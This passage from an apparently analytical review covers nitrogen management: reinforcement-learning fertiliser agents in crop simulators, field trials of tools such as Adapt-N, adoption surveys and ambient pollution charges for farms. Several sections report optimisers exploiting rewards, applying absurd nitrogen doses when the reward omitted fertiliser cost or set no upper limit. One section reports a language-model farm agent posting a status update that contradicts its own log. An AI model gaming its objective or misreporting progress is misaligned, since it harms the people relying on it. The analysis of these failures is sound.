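The free-nitrogen agent applied almost 20 tonnes of nitrogen per hectare, equivalent to applying the maximum dose on 124 days. It harvested 13 kg more maize than the profit agent. Measured by its own reward, it did about $15 better than the profit agent, nearly all because it used slightly less water.

Once the crop had enough nitrogen, applying more did not change the agent's reward, so the exact amount it applied is close to arbitrary. In Zaragoza the same reward led to 10,640 kg, according to Wu, Lai and colleagues (2024), in *CROPS*. They repeated the experiment with small language models as agents, and their agents applied about 10,000 kg in both places. They left out the leaching-penalty reward and did not report leaching.

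The default reward of Solow and colleagues and the yield option of Gui and colleagues deduct nothing for fertiliser, although a farmer always pays for it. An agent trained on such a reward uses a sensible amount only if something else limits it, such as a cap on doses or a simulator in which too much nitrogen harms the crop. DSSAT did not provide that limit here, because the simulated maize yielded normally even when given 20 tonnes of nitrogen.

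### Fertiliser, water and timing

Tao and colleagues also trained agents to control only fertiliser or only irrigation in Florida, with the production guide setting the other. Profit was $1,351 when the agent controlled irrigation and $1,062 when it controlled fertiliser, so better irrigation accounted for most of the extra profit.

The order seems to be reversed for leaching. Tao and colleagues do not report the amount leached in these runs, but they report leaching-penalty reward scores of 849 for trained irrigation and 1,217 for trained fertiliser. If yields stayed near 10,900 kg and the agents used about as much water or nitrogen as before, those scores imply roughly 170 kg of leaching with trained irrigation and 70 kg with trained fertiliser.

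The guide's nitrogen was both excessive and badly timed, and this comparison does not separate the effects of amount and timing. *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment that does, in which agents learned to fertilise unirrigated maize in the same Florida season and in Ames, Iowa, in 1999. Standard practice was a single dose when the plants had five leaves. The Florida agent also gave a single dose, so when both policies applied 80 kg of nitrogen, they differed only in the date.

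| Florida, 80 kg of nitrogen per hectare | Standard practice | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen taken up by the crop (kg/ha) | 66 | 105 |
| Nitrate leached (kg/ha) | 65 | 33 |
| Plant matter above ground (kg/ha) | 4,673 | 6,311 |

The agent halved nitrate leaching by applying nitrogen on a better date. The reward's leaching penalty was tiny, because each kilogram of leached nitrate cancelled the reward for only one kilogram of plant matter. The agent scored 167 points more than standard practice, of which 3 came from lower leaching and the rest from the bigger crop. The reward therefore mainly favoured growing more maize, which also reduced leaching because nitrogen that a crop has taken up cannot leach.

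In Iowa, simulated leaching was about 0.11 kg/ha whether the policy applied 160 or 280 kg of nitrogen. The penalty was therefore about a hundredth of a point out of more than 2,100, too small for the agent to learn from. The amount of nitrogen did not explain leaching in the Spanish season either, where survey-based farm practice leached 4.1 kg and the profit agent leached none, although both applied almost the same amount.

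Iowa's maize fields probably leach far more nitrogen than these simulations show. The Midwestern average from Goodkind and colleagues would imply leaching of about 65 kg out of 240. That may be far too high, but it is hundreds of times the simulated figure. Wu and colleagues' simulations ran only from late April to October at the latest, so their results leave out winter leaching.

### One known season

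Both experiments used one fixed weather year per site, and the researchers tested the agents on the same season they had trained them on. After hundreds of repetitions, an agent can in effect learn when it will rain, whereas the advice in a production guide has to work in most years. Part of the agents' advantage therefore comes from hindsight that a farmer would not have. In the unirrigated Florida season, letting the agent fertilise only every tenth day instead of on any day reduced plant matter by 9%, so the choice of day mattered a good deal.

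The baselines were also easy to beat. When the simulation followed the Florida guide, 213 of the 360 kg of nitrogen were lost, which left a lot of room for improvement. Wu and colleagues describe their Florida case as unrealistic because the simulated maize suffered a severe drought, whereas farmers there irrigate the crop. Over seasons with varying weather, the agent of Gautron and colleagues hardly changed leaching.

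### Learning without a leaching gauge

The agents received several quantities that farmers cannot readily measure, such as nitrate leaching and the crop's daily nitrogen uptake. Tao and colleagues therefore trained agents on the 12 variables that a farmer could observe, including rainfall, temperature, soil moisture and growth stage. Under every setting they tried, the agents ended up applying no nitrogen or water, much like the stalled language models of Gui and colleagues. Wu and colleagues' agents did better with ten observable variables, but their reward fell by 30% in Florida and 4% in Iowa.

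Tao and colleagues solved the problem with imitation learning. They ran the fully informed agent through the season and recorded what it observed and did each day. They then trained a second network to predict its actions from the 12 observable variables alone. In Florida, the imitator of the profit agent earned $1,408, about 1% less than the original, and leached 37 kg. The imitator of the leaching-penalty agent matched its original exactly.

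The second network may have achieved a perfect match just by memorising a calendar, because the day of the season is one of the 12 variables and the weather was the same in every run. Copying is also less reliable when the original agent keeps to a strict limit. Solow and colleagues trained networks to imitate an agent that never exceeded its limits on fertiliser and water for barley. The closest imitator exceeded them on an average of 0.33 days per season, and another on an average of 4.5 days.

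Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Agricultural Management Considering N2O Emission and Climate Variability with Uncertainties*, gave their agent ten observable variables and a memory of the last five days. It learned directly by reinforcement learning, without imitation, and did not collapse.

In all these methods, the agent needs the leaching figure only during training, when the simulator can supply it. A developer can therefore penalise leaching that no farmer can measure. But the agent learns to reduce simulated leaching, and nobody on the farm can check whether real leaching also falls. Regulators who rely on modelled losses have the same problem.

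### Penalties on leaching and nitrous oxide

Wang and colleagues also provide a rare comparison of environmental penalties. They trained agents on maize in Michigan, using 2012 weather, with three rewards, which penalised leaching, nitrous oxide or both. At a maize price of $0.16 per kilogram, the penalty weights correspond to about $24 per kilogram of leached nitrate and $80 per kilogram of nitrogen lost as nitrous oxide. Both are of the same order of magnitude as the higher damage estimates for these losses.

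| Penalty on | Yield (kg/ha) | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Irrigation (mm) | Leaching (kg/ha) | Nitrous oxide (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaching | 11,190 | 140 | 310 | 0.0009 | 0.314 |
| Nitrous oxide | 10,549 | 140 | 270 | 0.21 | 0.223 |
| Both | 11,305 | 180 | 300 | 0.175 | 0.251 |

The nitrous oxide penalty seems to have reduced emissions. The agent with only that penalty emitted 29% less nitrous oxide than the agent with only a leaching penalty, and harvested 6% less maize. Leaching was negligible in all three cases, so the table provides little evidence about leaching penalties. As in Florida, differences in how well each agent trained may also be larger than the effect of the penalty. By the published formula, the leaching-only agent would have scored about 1,307 on the combined reward, more than the 1,272 scored by the agent trained on that reward. Wang and colleagues say they tried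 other weights but report detailed results only for these.

The nitrous oxide figures are uncertain too. Gym-DSSAT does not predict nitrous oxide, so Wang and colleagues trained a neural network on 919 field samples and added its predictions to the reward. The network explained 65% of the variation in held-out samples. All the samples came from fields with 170 kg of nitrogen, and a separate formula scaled the predictions for other amounts. The agent tended to apply several small doses rather than the single large one in the data, so its reward depended on predictions for a practice absent from the network's training data.

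In a further test, Wang and colleagues raised the temperature by up to 3°C, varied the weather at random and retrained the agent at each level of warming. Compared with the agent trained on both penalties in the 2012 weather, the retrained agents used far less nitrogen and water and leached much less, but emitted more nitrous oxide, although the reward penalised both leaching and nitrous oxide. Wang and colleagues had not expected this, and their explanation is that the agents gave up some control of nitrous oxide to gain elsewhere in the total reward. They suggest replacing the penalty with a nitrous oxide budget, or training for several objectives without adding them into one number.

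### When prices fail to restrain an optimiser

*Agri-SCHOLAR* (Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) reports leaching over a longer run of seasons for a system that gives weekly advice on maize. Each week the system tests several dozen fertiliser and irrigation plans in the crop simulator APSIM and recommends the first week of the best one, rather than learning a policy. For the weather, it uses observations so far, a simulated seven-day forecast and data from a similar past year. A language model sets upper and lower limits for each dose based on agronomic guidance.

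The agent is trained to maximise profit minus charges for leaching, drainage below the roots and other damage. Over 11 simulated seasons in an irrigated part of South Asia, it reduced leaching by 53% and raised yield by 15% compared with the region's fixed calendar. In a rain-fed region, environmental charges fell by only 3%, probably because rain caused most of the drainage.

The leaching charge cannot explain much of the reduction. It made a kilogram of leached nitrogen cost as much as 1.2 kg of maize, compared with 25 kg in the Florida experiment. Average leaching cost the optimiser about $28 per hectare, while drainage cost it about $180, so the drainage charge probably did more to reduce leaching.

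Charan and colleagues then changed the limits on doses and kept the prices the same:

| Limits on doses | Average leaching (kg/ha) | Average profit after charges ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| Set by the language model each week | 22.5 | 7,025 |
| Fixed range | 23.9 | 7,200 |
| No upper limit | 473 | 1,683 |

Without an upper limit, the optimiser applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare and about 6,000 mm of irrigation in the first week of the 2019 season. About 3,271 kg of nitrogen leached. The yield was the same as with limits, and the season ended in a loss of $2,887.

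Charan and colleagues say that the optimiser exploited blind spots in the simulator and the reward. That fits some of the plans it made within the fixed range, such as a dose of 2.8 kg that no farmer could spread evenly, but it is a poor explanation for the dose of 6,062 kg. That much fertiliser cost about $3,900 at the optimiser's own prices, so a plan with an ordinary dose would almost certainly have scored better. More likely, the search failed because it tried only about 90 plans over a range with no upper end. The failure in Florida was different because nitrogen had no price there. Here both nitrogen and leaching had prices, but prices only help if the optimiser can find the cheaper plan, whereas a limit on the dose works even when the search is bad.

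### From the simulator to the field

Most of the recent work on making agents ready for farms concerns errors in the data they receive. Tao and colleagues added realistic errors to the imitator's weather and soil readings and ran it 400 times. Errors in soil moisture had little effect, but temperature errors of up to 2°C cut average profit by 14%. With all the errors together, profit averaged $1,185, still above the production guide's $984. However, profit varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of $422, so the agent must often have done worse than the guide.

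Yang (2026), in *Progressive Generalization Augmentation with Deeply Coupled RND-PPO and Domain-Prioritized Noise Injection*, reports similar losses for a standard agent, 12% from temperature errors and 20% from temperature and rainfall errors combined. Training on clean data for the first 800 of 2,000 seasons and then adding errors gradually reduced the combined loss to 5.6%. It is unclear which part of the method produced the improvement, because the paper reports the same score with either the gradual schedule or a separate exploration bonus removed.

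Yang's reward includes a leaching penalty, but the paper reports neither the penalty's weight nor any leaching results. This omission matters because the new agent used 298 mm of irrigation in Florida, compared with 160 mm for the best earlier method. Its nitrogen use works out at about 200 kg/ha, the same as that of Tao and colleagues' profit and free-water agents. Of those two, the agent that used more water leached more nitrogen. The new agent's robust profit may therefore have come with higher leaching.

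Even in simulation, an agent with accurate data can still cause nutrient losses. Solow and colleagues trained agents to grow potatoes with a penalty of 10,000 points for nutrient runoff, and hid rainfall, the fertiliser on the soil surface or both from some of them. The agents with nothing hidden caused less runoff but still caused some. Solow and colleagues advise caution in applying policies from their simulator in the field, because good results in simulation may not carry over.

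Errors in the simulator are harder to deal with than errors in a thermometer. Tao and colleagues proposed varying the weather and the crop model's parameters during training, so that the agent would not rely on one version of either. They also planned field trials with crop scientists in Illinois. They would judge the agent after harvest by its yield and its use of water and fertiliser, but they did not list leaching as a measure.

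## Do these systems reduce nitrogen loss on real farms?

Like the trials planned in Illinois, field trials of the nitrogen tools already available to farmers have mostly measured yield and fertiliser use rather than leaching. Researchers usually calculate leaching from the nitrogen rate or with a model. These tools are simpler than the reinforcement-learning agents, although many are also designed to find the most profitable nitrogen rate.

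### Strip trials on working farms

The best field evidence concerns Adapt-N, a program for maize that Cornell University developed and licensed for commercial sale in 2014. Many American farmers apply some nitrogen at planting and the rest, called the sidedress, once the crop is growing. Adapt-N simulates the soil and crop day by day with local weather data and recommends a sidedress rate:

recommendation = nitrogen needed for the expected yield − nitrogen already in the crop and soil − credit for a previous soybean crop − expected later gains minus losses − adjustment for prices and risk

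Losses enter this formula only as nitrogen that the farmer may have to replace. Their cost to other people is absent.

*Adapt-N Outperforms Grower-Selected Nitrogen Rates* (Sela et al., 2016) reports 113 trials in New York and Iowa from 2011 to 2014. Each farmer divided a field into strips, treated them all alike at planting, and then sidedressed some at Adapt-N's rate and the others at the farmer's own rate. Every trial repeated the comparison at least twice within the field.

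Adapt-N recommended less nitrogen than the farmer in 82% of the trials. Its average sidedress rate was 45 kg/ha (34%) lower, with no statistically significant change in yield. Profit rose by an average of $65 per hectare. At the prices in the study, about $49 of that came from buying less fertiliser.

Simulated nitrogen losses fell by 28 kg/ha, or 38%. The simulation used the model inside Adapt-N, so an error in the model could distort both the recommendation and the estimate of its benefit. The estimate also combines leaching with all gases, including harmless nitrogen gas, and excludes losses after 31 December. A reduction is believable, but its size is much less certain. If farmers apply 45 kg less nitrogen and harvest about as much, less is left over to escape or build up in the soil.

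Most of the people who ran the study worked at Cornell, and the farmers were volunteers. Yet a Science Societies text presents 125 strip trials of Adapt-N as independent validation. If those include the 113 trials, as seems likely, "independent" is too strong.

### Recommendations against the measured optimum

A strip trial with two nitrogen rates can show which one paid better, but not which rate would have been best. *Corn nitrogen rate recommendation tools' performance across eight US midwest corn belt states* (Ransom, Kitchen and colleagues, 2020) compared the recommendations of 31 tools with the economically optimal rate in each of 49 Midwestern maize trials, which Palmero and colleagues later analysed. The tools included soil tests, formulas based on expected yield, sensors that measure light reflected from the leaves, and one crop simulator, Maize-N, but not Adapt-N.

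The optimum nitrogen rate ranged from 0 to 315 kg/ha. Only ten of the tools gave higher recommendations where the optimum was higher, and the best of them, a soil nitrate test in late spring, explained 20% of the variation. Farmers' own rates did not track the optimum either, and were within 30 kg/ha of it in about 30% of the trials, compared with 13% to 44% for the tools. Maize-N, the tool most like the simulators used to train reinforcement-learning agents, was among the worst. Its recommendations for applications at planting were 70 kg/ha too low on average. Using the current season's weather data made its later recommendations less accurate at about half the sites.

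On average, farmers' rates were 24 kg/ha above the optimum for a single application at planting and 31 kg/ha above it for a split application. A tool that always found the optimum would have cut average nitrogen use by an eighth to a sixth. Adapt-N's average cut in Iowa, also 31 kg/ha, fits this well. Its cut in New York was larger, at 53 kg/ha, but farmers there sidedressed almost twice as much nitrogen as those in Iowa.

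All the tools except Maize-N gave similar returns, as expected when profit changes little near the most profitable nitrogen rate. But the formulas based on expected yield had the highest environmental costs. A farmer comparing profits would therefore have trouble telling which tools waste nitrogen. Ransom and colleagues estimated losses with a nitrogen balance, which may overstate the losses in a single season.

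Machine learning has not yet changed this picture much. *Combining Corn N Recommendation Tools for an Improved Economical Optimal* (Ransom, 2023) combines several tools using decision trees and a form of regression, and describes earlier improvements in predicting the optimum as modest. Arya and colleagues' method often recommended less nitrogen than a single statewide choice while keeping yields competitive. Both studies reanalysed the same 49 trials, so the four papers that use them all rely on one set of field experiments. None shows what happens when a farmer follows a machine-learning tool for several years.

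### Who uses the tools

*Variable rate technology adoption increasing* (2023), by the American Ag Network, reports survey data from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) on the use of variable-rate equipment, which can vary seed and pesticide as well as fertiliser. Farmers used it on 11.5% of the maize area in 2005 and 37.4% in 2016. For cotton, the share rose from 5.4% in 2007 to 22.7% in 2019. These figures do not measure how many farmers varied nitrogen rather than seed.

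By contrast, a broader USDA survey, *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025), found that 22% of farms reported using some form of precision agriculture, down from 27% in 2023. The share in Iowa fell from 54% to 42%. These percentages are a poor guide to how much land the technology covers, because the question includes everything from satellite guidance to robotic milking and USDA counts any place that sells $1,000 of agricultural products a year as a farm.

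According to Statistics Denmark's *Præcisionslandbrug 2025* (2025), 17% of Danish farms use software to plan and document varying nitrogen needs, and those farms have 44% of the farmed area, up from 19% in 2018. Only 7% of farms, with 27% of the area, use satellite or drone images to vary fertiliser. The area figures are upper limits, since a farmer may use a tool on only some fields.

Neither survey compares the nitrogen use of adopters with that of other farmers. A comparison would be hard to interpret because the two groups differ in size and probably also in soil, crops and management. Danish farms with nitrogen-planning software average 257 hectares, compared with 98 for all farms with crops. The observational evidence on adopters is mostly financial. USDA estimated that variable-rate technology raised profits on maize farms by about 1% in 2010. In *Precision Agriculture Returns Vary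 Widely Across Farm Operations*, St. James reports that precision technology helped less efficient farms most and highly efficient ones little.

### A company's figure

Companies claim much larger savings. *AI Could Help Farmers Cut Inputs, But Affordability is Key* (Printz, 2026) reports one such claim by Cem Ertal, co-founder of Topraq, which sells a system of sensors, plant sap analysis and AI. He said the sap analysis cut nitrogen use by 72% and the fertiliser bill by 21% in one block of a mandarin orchard in Adana, Turkey, while the trees carried more fruit.

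If the figures are accurate, this block could produce a good crop on far less nitrogen than before. But the system may not have caused the larger crop, because weather and the age of the trees also affect yield, and mandarin trees often alternate between heavy and light years. A block that started with a very high nitrogen rate could also cut its use by more than most, and a company that works with more than 400 farmers can choose which result to present. The 72% and 21% figures are consistent if nitrogen made up about 29% of the original fertiliser bill, assuming prices and all other fertiliser spending stayed the same. But Printz gives neither the original rate nor any measurement of leaching, so readers cannot work out how much pollution the system prevented.

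| | Adapt-N strip trials | Comparison of 31 tools | Topraq's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Sela and colleagues | Ransom and colleagues | Printz |
| Crop and place | Maize, New York and Iowa | Maize, eight Midwestern states | Mandarins, Adana |
| Size | 113 trials, 2011–14 | 49 trials, 2014–16 | One block |
| Comparison | Farmer's rate in the same field | Measured economic optimum | None described |
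| Nitrogen applied | 45 kg/ha less | From 94 kg/ha below farmers' average rate to 49 above, depending on the tool | 72% less |
| Yield | No significant change | Calculated from yield curves | More fruit |
| Nitrogen loss | Simulated, 28 kg/ha less | Estimated from a nitrogen balance | Not reported |

### Language models in charge of crops

Several people have let language-model agents manage plants on a very small scale. *Can AI Grow Corn?*, by Xu (2026), describes Farmer Fred, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude that was meant to organise the growing and sale of sweet corn from Iowa. The project's website called the agent fully autonomous, but its emails to Xu named three people as the real authorities.

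The agent's public log (2026) indicates that it controlled little. Every daily check completed between 9 and 15 June ended without action, and a question from the farmer about monitoring equipment went unanswered for days. The log records that planting finished on 22 May, yet on 12 June the agent posted that the seeds were still waiting in a truck. None of these entries concerns fertiliser.

In *Claude is growing a tomato plant*, the agent had more control over a much smaller crop. About every half hour, Claude read sensors around a single indoor tomato plant and decided when to run the light, heat mat, fan and water pump, with no human backup. The developer, Martin DeVido, was due to discuss the project, including a crash on day 30, at an Anthropic event in May 2026. The project shows that a language model can operate the equipment, but with one plant and no comparison, it doesn't show that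 the model uses water or nutrients better than a timer would.

*Mímir* (2026), from Michigan State and Ohio State universities, comes closer to a farm trial. Its language-model agent proposes daily irrigation, and a physical model of soil water checks each proposal before it is carried out. Across several sites, crops and years, the agent used about 51% less water than the historical schedules. Less irrigation could reduce leaching, but the evaluation replayed past seasons in a model. Morrison (2026), in *The first job AI found on farm?*, reports that the large British farms in a group called Catalyst Farming use AI mainly to organise data rather than to make decisions.

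### Why better advice may not mean less loss

The most profitable rate can be higher than the farmer's current rate. A tool that maximises profit tends to recommend the most nitrogen where the soil has already lost the most. In New York in 2013, heavy rain soon after planting washed out much of the early nitrogen. Adapt-N recommended more sidedress than the farmer had planned in 72% of the trials, and 22 kg/ha more on average. Sela and colleagues found that the tool raised profits most in such wet conditions, because the extra nitrogen prevented yield losses. In the trials of Ransom and colleagues, five sites had an optimum above 300 kg/ha, probably because excess rain had removed nitrogen from the soil.

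A bad tool can raise nitrogen use even in ordinary conditions. Indiana's formula, based on expected yield, recommended an average of 49 kg/ha more than the farmers' own rates. Most universities in the Corn Belt stopped recommending such formulas in the 1990s and early 2000s, but Ransom and colleagues say farmers still use them widely because they are simple.

Savings could also pay for more production, which economists call a rebound effect. A farmer who earns an extra $65 per hectare has no new reason to add nitrogen to the same field, because another kilogram costs the same and adds no more maize than before. To increase nitrogen use, the farmer would have to spend the money on more land or a crop that needs more nitrogen. If Adapt-N really cuts losses per hectare by 38%, the maize area would have to grow by about 61% to cancel the benefit, even if the extra land had previously lost no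 nitrogen. An extra $65 per hectare seems unlikely to fund that much expansion, and a 1% rise in profit even less likely. A smaller rebound is possible, but the strip trials could not have detected it because they compared strips within existing fields.

National figures from Denmark do not point to an expansion either. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of farmland on farms with nitrogen-planning software rose from 37% to 44%, while the total farmed area shrank by about 1%. Any land those farms took over from neighbours would not have added to the total. The figures do not show whether farmers switched to crops that need more nitrogen, and Danish law also limits how much nitrogen they can apply.

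The third problem is that farmers can ignore the advice. In a strip trial they apply the recommended rate because the protocol requires it, but on the rest of the farm they may add extra nitrogen in case of a bad year. Adding back the 45 kg that Adapt-N saved would cost about $49 per hectare, the price of roughly 250 kg of maize, or 2 to 3% of a good Midwestern crop. A farmer who doubts the tool could easily consider that worth paying, and such doubts are reasonable given how badly most tools predicted the optimum.

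Ransom and colleagues attribute over-application partly to this kind of insurance, and the farmers in their study averaged 24 to 31 kg/ha above the optimum. This evidence is indirect, because nobody gave those farmers a recommendation and recorded whether they followed it. The recommendations also include some insurance. Adapt-N adjusts its rate for the risk of applying too little, and a free regional calculator averaged 16 to 19 kg/ha above the optimum at the 36 sites where Ransom and colleagues could test it. In *Evaluation of Variable Rate Nitrogen Technologies for Corn in Minnesota*, Vetsch, Carlson and Miller write that farmers and their advisers must ensure the crop has enough nitrogen, because nitrogen usually returns more than any other input.

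### Where profit already cuts pollution

Despite these problems, there is a good argument that precision tools already reduce pollution without any environmental objective. Many farmers apply more nitrogen than is profitable, so software that saves them money also removes some of the nitrogen that could escape, even if no government measures leaching or sets a price for it. Adapt-N's results support this argument and may understate the benefit. Farmers who trust a tool to show when the crop needs more nitrogen can apply less at planting, when heavy rain is most likely to wash it away before the crop can use it. The strip trials could not measure that benefit because both treatments received the same amount of nitrogen at planting.

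The argument is strongest for farms that apply far too much nitrogen. In 46% of the trials on fields with a recent history of manure, Adapt-N recommended no sidedress because it estimated that the manure and the nitrogen applied at planting would be enough. The argument is also stronger for dry or average springs than for wet ones. In dry or average springs, Adapt-N recommended 55 kg/ha less than the farmers did. The argument also depends on the tool being accurate in the farmer's region, and many of the 31 tools that Ransom and colleagues compared don't meet that condition.

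By this argument, a farmer who already applies the economic optimum would not reduce losses further, however much nitrogen still escapes. At a site that Ransom and colleagues use as an example, maize fertilised at the optimum still lost an estimated 69 kg of nitrogen per hectare. If a farmer applied 30 kg too much on the invented field, about the same excess as in those trials, 54.1 kg/ha would leach. A perfect profit-maximising tool would cut that by 11.7 kg, half of the 23.4 kg reduction that would be worthwhile if the damage to other people were counted.

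## Can polluters be charged when only the total can be measured?

On the invented field, a charge of $5 for every kilogram of nitrogen that leaches would lower the most profitable application rate to 144 kg, giving the farmer a reason to make the rest of the worthwhile cut. An optimiser that counts the charge as a cost would recommend that rate.

To charge farms for their pollution, the government has to know how much leached from each one. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, explains that it usually doesn't, because monitoring every farm costs too much and the same farming practice can produce very different amounts of pollution depending on the weather. She also criticises two common substitutes. Rules that require particular practices are inflexible unless officials tailor them to each site, and a tax on soil loss penalises farms whose soil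 may never reach a river.

A single gauge can often measure the total pollution that a group of farms releases into a stream. Segerson (1988) proposed charging every farm according to that total, whatever its own share. Economists call this an ambient charge or ambient tax.

### Segerson's formula

If x is the measured total and x̄ is the target, each farm pays

t(x − x̄) + k when the total exceeds the target

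t(x − x̄) when it does not

In the second case the amount is zero or negative, so the farm receives money if the total is below the target. The rate t is a charge per kilogram, and k is a fixed penalty for missing the target. Either can work without the other. Segerson sets them so that a farmer who abates slightly more saves as much in expected charges as the extra abatement costs:

t alone = cost of slightly more abatement ÷ expected fall in the total

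k alone = cost of slightly more abatement ÷ rise in the probability of meeting the target

On the invented field at 144 kg, using one kilogram less nitrogen costs the farmer about $1.44 in profit and prevents about 0.288 kg of leaching, so t comes to $5. To set k, the regulator also needs to know how the weather affects the total. If one kilogram less nitrogen on one farm raised the group's chance of meeting its target by 2 percentage points, k would be $72.

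The formula adapts an idea about teamwork that the economist Bengt Holmström published in 1982. When a team shares the value of what it produces, each member who works harder puts in all the extra effort but gets only part of the benefit, so everyone works too little. Holmström showed that no way of sharing solves this if payments to the team must add up to exactly the value of its output. The solution is to let them add up to more or less. For pollution, that means charging every farm for the whole damage from an extra kilogram, so that ten farms together pay ten times the damage. Segerson saw no reason why a regulator's receipts should have to equal the damage.

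The charge leaves farmers free to choose how they cut pollution, and it gives them a reason not to fertilise just before rain. A charge on fertiliser would not give them that reason, even though changing only the application date halved leaching in one of the Florida simulations.

Segerson's result assumes that farmers care about the average bill and not its variability. It also assumes that each farmer makes the best choice given what the others do, so that nobody wants to change (a Nash equilibrium). The regulator must know the costs of abatement, the damage, and how each farm affects the total, which in practice requires a model of the catchment. Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, adds that the group must be small enough for its members to recognise that they affect the total. A farmer who thinks the total is fixed will treat the charge as an unavoidable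 cost and change nothing.

### Ten farms on one stream

Suppose ten one-hectare copies of the invented field drain into one stream. At the efficient rate of 144 kg, they leach 307.4 kg of nitrogen in total, which the regulator sets as the target. Each farm pays $5 for every kilogram the total is above the target and receives $5 for every kilogram the total is below it.

A farm that moves from 144 to 180 kg of nitrogen gains $25.92 in profit. It also adds 11.66 kg to total leaching, which raises its own bill by $58.32, so it is better off staying at 144 kg. This is true whatever the other nine farms do, because their leaching changes the size of the bill but not the cost of adding another kilogram.

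If the regulator instead splits the bill equally among the ten farms, each farm pays only 50 cents for each kilogram it adds. The most profitable rate is then about 176 kg, close to the rate without a charge. Holmström described the same problem in teams whose members share their output.

The ten farms could also coordinate. Each kilogram that one farm prevents earns the group $50, which is ten times the damage it avoids, so the group does best if every farm cuts its nitrogen to about 51 kg.

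| Arrangement | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Total leaching (kg) | Charge per farm ($) | Balance after damage ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 180 | 424.0 | 0 | 1,396 |
| $5 per farm, each decides alone | 144 | 307.4 | 0 | 1,428 |
| $5 split ten ways | 176 | 408.4 | 51 | 1,403 |
| $5 per farm, all coordinate | 51 | 126.4 | −905 | 1,214 |

Coordination leaves society worse off than no charge. Each farm gives up $305 of profit to collect $905, and the government pays about $9,050 for a reduction worth $905 to the people downstream.

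### Weather, delay and the size of the bill

If a wet winter adds 100 kg to the total, each of the ten farms owes $500, almost a third of its return after fertiliser, even if they all applied exactly 144 kg. Segerson replies that farmers receive payments in the same way when the weather is good, and that credits and charges can accumulate over several years before anyone settles the account. This helps farmers who can absorb a bad year more than those who have little cash or dislike risk.

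Weather also complicates a version of the charge that pays farmers nothing when the total is below the target. Suppose rain alone pushes the total above the target in half of all years. An extra kilogram then costs the farmer $2.50 on average, and the most profitable rate is 160 kg. The regulator would have to double the charge to bring that rate back to 144 kg. Segerson (2022), in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management*, notes that uncertainty changes how high such a charge should be, but not necessarily how high a charge that also pays out should be.

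Delay may be a bigger problem for nitrogen. If leached nitrate took ten years to reach the gauge, a farmer who discounts the future at 5% a year would value a $5 charge at about $3.07 today, and would apply 156 kg of nitrogen. A tenant who expected to leave before then would ignore the charge. Current farmers would also be paying for nitrogen their predecessors applied. According to Segerson's review, regulators can adapt group incentives to pollutants that accumulate. Doing so for nitrate would require an estimate of the delay, which researchers often cannot supply.

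The charge can also take nearly all of a farm's return. If the regulator charged for all leaching instead of only the excess over a target, each of the ten farms would owe $1,537 of its $1,582 return, compared with $154 under an ordinary charge on its own leaching. Setting the target at the efficient total removes this burden, at least in an average year.

Karp offers a different reply. He assumes that the regulator raises the charge each year while pollution exceeds the target and lowers it when pollution is below the target. Farms then have a reason to cut pollution now to keep the future charge low. That reason is stronger under an ambient charge, because a higher rate would apply to everyone's pollution and not just to the farm's own. A lower rate is therefore enough to hold pollution at the target. Karp finds that the bill is smaller under an ambient charge than under an individual one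 when

number of farms + 1 > (r × s) ÷ (α × e)

where r is the discount rate, s is the fixed charge that would achieve the target, α is the speed at which the charge adjusts, and e is the target per farm. For the ten farms, with a 5% discount rate, the ambient charge costs less if each 100 kg of excess raises the rate by more than about 7 cents a year. That is a modest adjustment. But the formula assumes that each farm takes the other farms' whole future course of pollution as given, which Karp acknowledges is a weakness. In *Experimental evidence on dynamic pollution tax policies*, a laboratory study of charges that adjust in this way, groups met the pollution standard on average under both ambient and individual charges.

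### Careful farms and cooperating farms

Under Segerson's scheme, a careful farm pays the same as a careless one. *Contracting for Nonpoint-Source Pollution Abatement* (1998) points out that everyone pays the penalty when the group misses its target, including those who took steps to reduce their pollution. In the ten-farm example, one farm that moves to 180 kg costs each of the other nine $58.32. Segerson acknowledged in 1985 that neither a pure charge nor a pure penalty compensates farmers who do more than their share. She suggested combining the two and giving good performers different rates, but a regulator who cannot observe individual farms will have trouble identifying them.

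A fixed penalty creates another difficulty. Suppose, leaving weather aside, that each farm pays $100 if the total exceeds 307.4 kg and nothing otherwise. If nine farms apply 144 kg, the tenth will too, because going up to 180 kg would gain it $25.92 and cost it $100. But if nine apply 180 kg, they leach 381.6 kg between them, so the tenth cannot meet the target even by applying nothing and might as well apply 180 kg too. Both outcomes are stable, and the penalty does not determine which one occurs. The target can also be met unfairly. If one farm stays at 180 kg, the others can make up for it by cutting to about 139 kg, which costs them about $33 each, less than the penalty.

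Cooperation between farms is harder to deal with, because the right charge depends on whether they cooperate. Millock and Salanié (2005), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, divide n polluters into teams of k that maximise their joint profit. If t* is the right charge for polluters who act alone, the right ambient charge for the teams is t*/k. For the ten farms, that means $5 if each acts alone, $2.50 if they work in pairs and 50 cents if all ten cooperate. If the regulator charges $5 and the farms work in pairs, the result would be 120 kg of nitrogen per hectare instead of 144.

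The regulator wants to set a lower ambient charge for groups of neighbours that cooperate well, but it usually cannot tell which groups do, and asking them doesn't help. Cooperative groups cope better with high charges, so if groups choose from a menu of ambient charges, the more cooperative ones never end up with a lower charge than the others. Millock and Salanié propose offering each group a choice between a low ambient charge and individual monitoring with an ordinary pollution tax. Groups that cannot cooperate choose monitoring, and the regulator saves the cost of monitoring the rest. Apart from the monitoring costs, this is efficient if every group cooperates either fully or not at all, but only approximately efficient if some cooperate partially. It also requires individual monitoring to be possible at a reasonable cost, which is doubtful for nitrate leaching.

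A simpler way to prevent collusion is to stop paying farms when the total is below the target. According to Segerson's review, if farms are charged only for the excess over the efficient total, they gain nothing by colluding, because they already pay nothing when they meet that target. In the ten-farm example, the coordinating group would stay at 144 kg. This works less well when the weather is uncertain, because a group can then cut further to reduce the chance of a charge.

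### A threat instead of a charge

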